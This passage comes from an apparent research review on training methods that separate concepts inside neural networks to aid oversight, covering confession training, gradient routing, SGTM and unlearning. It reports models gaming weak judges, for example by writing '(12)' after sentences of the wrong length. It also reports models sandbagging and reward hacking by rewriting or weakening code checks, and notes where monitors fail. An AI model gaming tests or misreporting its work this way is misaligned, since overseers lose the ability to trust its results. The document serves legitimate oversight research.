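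On further tasks of the anticipated kind, the advantage was again 0.17 with few examples. With many examples it was only 0.02, which could be due to chance. The ordinary networks had apparently kept much of the necessary information, but in a form that took more examples to use. For oversight, this is a reason to add labels such as "harmful" during training rather than rely on a probe afterwards, especially when examples of the worst behaviour are rare. The benefit applied to tasks that needed the chosen distinctions, so a label for harm would not necessarily help detect deception.

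### Penalising connections

Developers can discourage sharing with a penalty instead of changing the tasks. *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* describes a network that received two seven-bit numbers, $a$ and $b$, and had to compute $a+b$, $ab$, $a^2$, $b^2$ and $a(a+b)$. It had three hidden layers of 300 units and a separate set of outputs for each calculation. The loss included an L1 penalty, equal to the average absolute weight times a strength $l$, which drove unneeded weights towards zero.

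To measure specialisation, the researchers estimated how much each rule's output would change if they removed a single weight. For each rule, they counted only the most important quarter of the weights in each layer. If $p_r$ is the share of a weight's importance that belongs to rule $r$, the weight's score is

$$z = \frac{\sum_r p_r^2 - \tfrac15}{1-\tfrac15}$$

A weight that matters equally to all five rules scores 0, one that matters equally to two rules scores 0.375, and one that matters to a single rule scores 1. The score of a block of weights is the average of its $z$ values, with more important weights counting more.

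Without a penalty, the deepest block scored 0.277. Its score rose to 0.481 at a penalty strength of 1 and 0.883 at 5, then levelled off, with a score of 0.874 at 10. The first block remained weakly specialised throughout. A penalty on the squares of the weights had much less effect on the deeper blocks, since it shrinks weights without removing them.

When the researchers kept only the weights important to one rule, the network still computed that rule well but did worse on the others. They also connected the parts for addition and multiplication to compute $a(a+b)$ without retraining. With penalty strengths of 5 and 10, the connected parts did at least as well as the full network.

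These results show specialisation by task, which is different from separation by concept. Two rules can have their own weights near the output and still depend on the same concept in earlier layers. The early layers remained shared, so an explanation based on an early feature would not show which rule that feature served. A penalty might give an oversight task its own late weights without ensuring that the task relied on the concept its name suggests.

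Giving a task more importance in training is not a reliable way to isolate it either. The researchers made errors on one rule count five times as much as errors on the others:

| Rule with more weight | Effect on that rule | Average effect on other rules |
|---|---|---|
| $a+b$ | Worse | Worse |
| $ab$ or $a(a+b)$ | Better | Better |
| $a^2$ or $b^2$ | Better | Worse |

They also measured how much better each rule's set of weights performed on its own rule than on the other four. This margin was largest when the extra importance helped every rule, and much smaller when it helped one rule but hurt the others. A developer who gave an oversight label extra importance could therefore make other outputs worse without making the oversight concept any more separate.

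The networks were tiny, including the small transformer that showed a similar pattern. The researchers knew all five rules in advance and gave each its own outputs, but a language model has no fixed list of tasks or separate output for each. Their mathematical analysis suggests that separation becomes less stable when features are strongly correlated, as harm and refusal usually are. They did not determine when a penalty separates functions and when it destroys useful shared structure.

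A network trained with a penalty on its activations, rather than its weights, can still represent concepts along separate directions. When Johnston and Fusi added a weak activation penalty to their networks, activity became much sparser and the probes performed only slightly worse.

### A separate output for oversight

A developer can also add a separate head for the overseer's question, alongside the head for the model's ordinary task. If the two heads' labels always agree in training, both heads can use the same direction, so the extra head doesn't separate the concepts. If the labels sometimes disagree, the shared layers must preserve the information that distinguishes them, though not necessarily in separate units. The results of Maziarka and colleagues suggest that separate heads help somewhat, but each of their heads also had a different task.

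OpenAI has instead tried rewarding honesty separately from the answer. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes training a model to follow its answer with a "confession" that lists what a good answer should have achieved, whether the model achieved it, and any uncertainties or conflicts. A judge model rewards the confession only for honesty. Admitting a fault does not reduce the reward for the answer, so a model that cheated can keep that reward and earn another for saying so.

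Barak and colleagues argue that honesty should usually be the easiest way to earn the second reward. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50% chance of fooling the tests. The reward for the answer then favours cheating. But confessing may be easy, because the model can show how it cheated. Honesty earns more of the second reward if the judge accepts an honest confession more than half the time and a false one only half the time.

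One experiment used a deliberately weak judge to grade both the model's answers and its confessions. The model had to write sentences of specified lengths, and the judge was bad at counting words. During training, the model learned to write "(12)" after sentences that did not have 12 words, and the judge became worse at detecting failures in the answers. The confessions still became nearly 100% accurate.

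In terms of the groups that Meng and colleagues describe, a model can earn the reward for its answer by distinguishing only between answers that the judge accepts and answers that it rejects. An honest confession also requires the model to distinguish sentences that have 12 words from sentences that are merely labelled "(12)". The second reward therefore favours a model that distinguishes real from apparent success. This works only if the confession judge can recognise the difference once it is pointed out, because the training uses no verified labels.

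Answers and confessions are rewarded separately, but the same weights write both, and the model can draw on the activations behind its answer while it confesses. Barak and colleagues see this as an advantage over a separate monitor, because those activations may contain reasoning that the model never wrote down. Sharing weights also means that every update that makes answers more persuasive changes the weights that write confessions. The word-counting experiment shows that confessions can stay accurate while answers get more deceptive, but it tested only one simple kind of cheating.

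On other tests, where the model had misbehaved, training made it more likely to admit that it had failed an objective because of the misbehaviour. The exception was sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test), where the trained model often admitted giving wrong answers but not that it had done so to avoid a consequence of scoring well. Confessions were also less reliable when the model had misunderstood the task than when it had broken the rules intentionally, and they cover only what the overseer asks about. In many comparisons, a monitor that read confessions did worse than one that read the model's written reasoning, although confessions sometimes improved monitoring.

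None of these results show whether the second reward changed the concepts inside the model. A model could learn to report a distinction it already represented, without its concepts becoming any more separate. Researchers could investigate this by comparing the directions for real and apparent success before and after the training. Barak and colleagues propose a different comparison, between confessions about the model's own answers and confessions about answers written by another model. Greater accuracy about its own answers would suggest that the model uses information from its activations that is missing from the text.

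## Routing gradients to keep concepts apart

Adding tasks or penalties can encourage a network to separate its concepts, but neither lets developers choose where a concept will be stored. Gradient routing, a training method that Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Gradient Routing*, does. It has four steps:

1. Label some of the training data, such as all articles about biology.
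2. Reserve a region of the network for that data, such as a few units in several layers.
3. Run the whole network on each example as usual and compute the error.
4. When sending the error back through the layers, multiply the gradients by a mask that depends on the example's label.

For labelled examples, the mask is usually 1 inside the region and 0 outside it. For all others, it is 1 everywhere. The network can therefore use everything it computes to process a biology article, but training on that article updates only the biology region. After training, developers can ablate the region to remove what it has learned.

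### One training step

Take an invented layer with four units, where units 3 and 4 form the biology region. The layer feeds one sigmoid output, and the current example is a biology text for which the correct answer is "true". Each unit reads a single input with a value of 1. The score is

$$0.6\times 1.0-0.5\times 2.0+0.4\times 0.5+0.4\times 0.5=0$$

so the predicted probability is 0.5 and the error, $y-p$, is 0.5. With a step size of 0.1, the rules described earlier for joint training (error times outgoing weight for an incoming weight, error times activation for an outgoing one) give these changes:

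| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Outgoing weight | 0.6 | −0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Change in incoming weight, no mask | +0.030 | −0.025 | +0.020 | +0.020 |
| Change in incoming weight, with mask | 0 | 0 | +0.020 | +0.020 |
| Change in outgoing weight, with or without mask | +0.050 | +0.100 | +0.025 | +0.025 |

To apply the mask $m$, the network replaces each activation $a$ with

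$$m\,a+(1-m)\,\text{stop}(a)$$

where $\text{stop}(a)$ has the same value as $a$ but a derivative of zero. The activation itself stays the same, and only its gradient shrinks. This is why the last row does not depend on the mask: the biology text can no longer change what units 1 and 2 respond to, but it still changes how the output uses them.

### Digits and California

Cloud and colleagues first tested the method on a network that compresses images of handwritten digits into a code of 32 numbers and then rebuilds them. They routed the digits 0 to 4 to one half of the code and 5 to 9 to the other, and added a penalty on large activations. They then trained separate networks to rebuild every digit from one half alone. The network given the half for 5 to 9 could rebuild those digits but produced almost the same image for all the others. Ordinary training does not produce this separation as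 easily, because a code learned from only one set of digits also captures the other set well.

One experiment routed the gradients for the single token "California" to one of the numbers passed between the layers of a 303-million-parameter language model. Increasing that number steered the model towards text about California. The tokens most closely aligned with it also included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", although the mask had never applied to them.

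### Absorption

Cloud and colleagues use the term "absorption" for this spread to related, unlabelled data, and suggest that it happens in three stages. Training on the labelled data creates broadly useful features in the region. These features then help to predict the related unlabelled data, which reduces the error on that data. The smaller error gives the rest of the network a weaker training signal to learn the same features.

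The explanation requires the region to be active on unlabelled data. DEMix, a comparison method that gives each kind of data its own part of the network and uses only one part at a time, showed no absorption.

If absorption is reliable, developers don't need to find every example of what they want to isolate. Cloud and colleagues tried this in a small game in which an agent on a grid of 25 squares should reach a diamond and avoid a ghost. When the agent reached one of them, the training signal included which one it was only if that square was under oversight. The agent could see which squares were under oversight.

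The agent's network had one part for each goal. When an episode ended on an overseen square, training updated only the part for the goal reached. Other episodes updated the whole network. After training, the researchers used only the part for diamonds. With 5% of squares under oversight, it did about as well as the alternatives with six times as much oversight. An agent trained in the ordinary way, with a penalty for reaching an overseen ghost, learned to avoid overseen ghosts but seek out nearby ones that were not overseen.

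The game is very simple. The approach works only if the network still behaves sensibly without the ablated part. Cloud and colleagues also found that results depended heavily on which data they routed, which region they chose and how strong the mask was.

### Selective Gradient Masking

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) improved the method with Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), which masks the gradients of the weights instead of those of the activations. In the four-unit example, the outgoing weights of units 1 and 2 would then stay fixed too. The error would still pass back through all four units, so reserved weights in lower layers would receive their normal training signal, including the part through units 1 and 2 that the original mask blocks.

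SGTM sends each example along one of three routes:

| Example | Parts used to make the prediction | Parts that change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | Whole network | Biology region only |
| Confidently labelled as something else | Everything except the biology region | Everything except the biology region |
| No confident label | Whole network | Whole network |

The second route teaches the rest of the network to work without the region. Absorption can occur on the third.

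Shilov and colleagues trained a language model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia, where biology articles made up 3.7% of the text. In each layer, they reserved 64 of 4,096 units and one of 32 attention heads, which pass information between positions in the text. After training, they set the weights of the reserved units and heads to zero. They compared the result with two models trained on filtered data. The weak filter removed the biology articles, and the strict filter also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and environmental science.

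The table shows how much less compute an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss. A high value means the tested model performs poorly on the subject.

| Knowledge | SGTM | Weak filter | Strict filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 99% | 95% | 96% |
| Medicine, chemistry and environment | 38% | 7% | 67% |
| General | 5% | −10% | −15% |

SGTM's loss of general knowledge was therefore equivalent to losing about 5% of the training compute (another passage of the paper gives 6%). The filtered models did better than the ordinary one because they used the same compute to train on more general text. SGTM removed the most biology but also lost much more knowledge of neighbouring subjects than the weak filter did. Some of that loss may be biology that medical articles contain, and some may be useful knowledge that the region absorbed.

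The removal was hard to reverse. Shilov and colleagues retrained each model partly on biology until it matched the ordinary model. This took 350 steps with SGTM, 325 with the weak filter, 350 with the strict filter, and only 50 with RMU, which suppresses knowledge in a model after training.

To study wrong labels, they trained smaller models on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove the models' ability in Spanish. In one run, a fifth of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, had no label. After ablation, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, which is 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. In their largest model, with 64 million parameters, this share stayed between 0.5% and 2% when up to 40% of the Spanish was unlabelled. The share was higher in smaller models. With a filter, it is always 100%, because the model trains on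 every Spanish story the filter misses.

They also varied how much English was wrongly labelled as Spanish. SGTM removed more Spanish than filtering did, except when all the Spanish was labelled, but its model was usually worse at English than the filtered one.

The evidence for absorption as the cause is mixed. Unlabelled Spanish text changed the reserved weights proportionally more than the others, as expected if absorption occurred. But the other weights changed only slightly less for Spanish than for English, which is hard to reconcile with how little Spanish they retained. Shilov and colleagues suggest that the direction of the changes may matter more than their size.

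Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, trained models of up to 5 billion parameters with a separate module for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Developers could switch on a module only for users who need it. When half of the training data had no label, a model with a subject's module switched off was still as capable in that subject as an ordinary model trained with 60% of the usual compute. The figure for filtering was 85%, so filtering removed less of the subject. Roland and colleagues think absorption explains the advantage of modules but did not test this directly. They also don't know whether the separation would survive the later training that turns a language model into an assistant.

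### Does separation reduce the damage?

If suppressing a shared concept also damages good behaviour, as the argument about monitoring concluded, the same removal should do less damage in a model that keeps the concepts further apart. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) tested this by varying the model while keeping the data and the removal methods fixed.

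Wybitul and colleagues trained six models of 254 million parameters on Wikipedia, with the same biology region as Shilov and colleagues. The models trained normally at first, then used SGTM for the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the steps. Mixing SGTM and ordinary steps at random would have given less control over how strongly biology was separated, because absorption could separate it strongly even when only a few steps used SGTM. They left the region in place after training because they wanted to remove the biology by other methods.

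To measure separation, they took 1,024 texts from each subject area, averaged the last layer's activations over each text and scaled the result to length 1. Each area then forms a cloud of points. They compared the clouds in three ways:

- The Variance Entanglement Score compares the spread within the clouds with the distance between them.
- Maximum mean discrepancy maps the points into a space where differences in the clouds' shapes also shift their averages, then takes the squared distance between the averages.
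- The sliced Wasserstein distance measures how far the points of one cloud would have to move to match the other, averaged over 512 random directions.

All three showed biology moving away from the other text as the share of SGTM steps grew. Most of the change came between 40% and 60%, so the six models effectively form two groups. Biology also moved away from medicine, chemistry and environmental science, by about two thirds as much. As a control, Wybitul and colleagues measured the distance between those neighbouring subjects and the remaining text, both of which SGTM had treated the same way. That distance also grew, but only a quarter to a third as much.

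They then applied three unlearning methods, which remove knowledge from a trained model. They tried four to six settings per method, with five random seeds each, and compared the models once average loss on biology had risen by 0.4. At that point, a model typically gives the correct next token about a third less probability than before.

| Method | How it works | Loss of other knowledge: ordinary model compared with the most separated ones |
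|---|---|---|
| Weighted Gradient Ascent | Raises the error on biology, especially for tokens predicted with confidence, while lowering it on other text | About 4 times as much |
| Weight Divergence Regularization | Trains on other text while pushing the weights away from their original values | 1.3 times as much |
| RMU | Pushes the activations for biology in random directions while holding those for other text in place | About 4 times as much |

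The result for Weight Divergence Regularization is weak because the error ranges overlap. RMU did so little damage to every model that a fourfold difference is small in absolute terms, and the model with 20% SGTM steps did about as well as the most separated ones. On the neighbouring subjects, which none of the methods tried to protect, Weighted Gradient Ascent again did about four times as much damage in the ordinary model. The models ranked in the same order under Weight Divergence Regularization, but with overlapping errors, and in no clear order under RMU.

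Wybitul and colleagues caution that they could not change separation alone, because a different training procedure may alter other properties of the model. One likely confounder is that SGTM concentrates biology knowledge in a few weights, which could make it easier to remove even if its activations overlapped with those for other subjects. Another is how much biology the models had learned before ablation. At that point, Shilov and colleagues' standard SGTM model had only as much biology knowledge as an ordinary model trained with 85% less compute. Ablations that raise loss equally may therefore remove different things from models that start with different amounts of knowledge.

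Even so, the experiment is better evidence than earlier comparisons, which changed the data or the removal method instead of the model. The difference was in the same direction for all three methods and large for two of them.

### From topics to behaviours

Overseers mostly worry about behaviours rather than topics such as biology. In *Gradient Routing*, a talk about the method, Turner (2024) gives the example of a model that learns both to help with research and to model human psychology. Developers would like to keep the model's research ability without it using its model of psychology to manipulate them.

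The main obstacle is labelling the data. A classifier can usually recognise a biology article from its text, but the same false sentence can be a lie, a joke or a line in a play, and existing deception probes fail to make this distinction. Planning is part of almost every long task, so if developers labelled all of it, the region would learn much of what makes the model useful. To label only the planning that serves deception, they would first need a way to recognise it.

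Absorption could make up for missing labels, but developers can't choose what a region absorbs. For example, "Oregon" was absorbed along with "California", though no one had asked for it. A deception region might also absorb the ability to write fiction or recognise a scam.

The best evidence that routing can work for a behaviour comes from reward hacking, in which a model earns its training reward by cheating. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) added two small sets of new units to existing language models, one to keep and one to remove. A monitor checked each answer for cheating. Flagged answers updated only the removable units, at double strength, and all other answers updated both sets. The model also trained on separate tasks with the removable units switched off.

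In the main experiment, Qwen3-8B had to solve arithmetic puzzles and return both its solution and the code that checked it. It could cheat by replacing the check with one that always passes, by deleting a rule from the check, or by changing the puzzle. The monitor detected only the first kind. When Ward and colleagues subtracted reward for flagged answers, the model stopped using that cheat but deleted a rule in about 26% of its answers.

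With routing, the model cheated in up to 38% of its answers during training. Removing the extra units lowered cheating of all kinds to nearly zero, and the model still solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than before training. When both sets of units learned from every answer, removing one set left cheating at about 22%, so the drop to nearly zero depended on routing.

Absorption may explain little of this success. A model that already earns full reward with the detectable cheat gains nothing from the undetectable ones, and in this experiment it never learned them. In some simpler tasks, undetectable cheats occurred throughout training and routing still reduced them. But unlike Shilov and colleagues, Ward and colleagues found no strong difference in how much the two sets of units changed, and they call their own evidence for absorption weak.

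They also trained a larger model, Qwen3-32B, on records of coding agents, half of which cheated. Only a fifth of the cheating was labeled. When a prompt explicitly told the model to cheat, it did not cheat in any of 99 tasks, whereas a model trained only on honest records cheated in about 30%. Without that prompt, most methods led to little cheating, so the benefit was less clear. They ran the training only once for each method.

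Cheating on a test is easier to label than deception. The monitors in the reinforcement learning experiments were simple rules, and Ward and colleagues chose tasks in which penalties were known to fail. Routing can also fail if a model starts to cheat in every answer, because it then has no honest answers left to learn from, and useful skills may end up in the units that developers later remove.

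An informal experiment, *Can steering vectors drive gradient routing?*, tried to avoid labelling the model's answers. It compared activations on pairs of honest and cheating solutions to find a "cheating" direction, but the direction was too imprecise to sort the model's own answers. Using the direction only to set the starting weights of two removable parts worked better. Removing one part lowered cheating from 53% to 20%. However, a control with the direction reversed ended at 22%, so the direction may explain little of the improvement.

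An overseer may also want to read a concept instead of removing it. Cloud and colleagues suggest treating strong activity in a region as a sign that the model is using the corresponding capability. This requires the region to learn the capability well, which standard SGTM did not achieve with biology. With looser masks and a larger region, the full model performed as well on biology as an ordinary model trained with only 30% less compute, and ablation still reduced its performance to that of a model trained with 88% less. *Monitorable-by-design architectures for a post-Astra world* (Watts and Sokol, 2026) proposes giving large models compartments for dangerous capabilities, planning and deception, and monitoring which ones are active together, but it reports no experiments.

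Routing whole conversations, like adding extra labels, cannot separate harm from refusal if the model refuses every harmful request in the data. A "harm" region would learn both, and removing it could remove both. Cloud and colleagues' masks can differ from token to token, so developers could instead route the tokens of the request and the reply to different regions. None of these experiments tried that.
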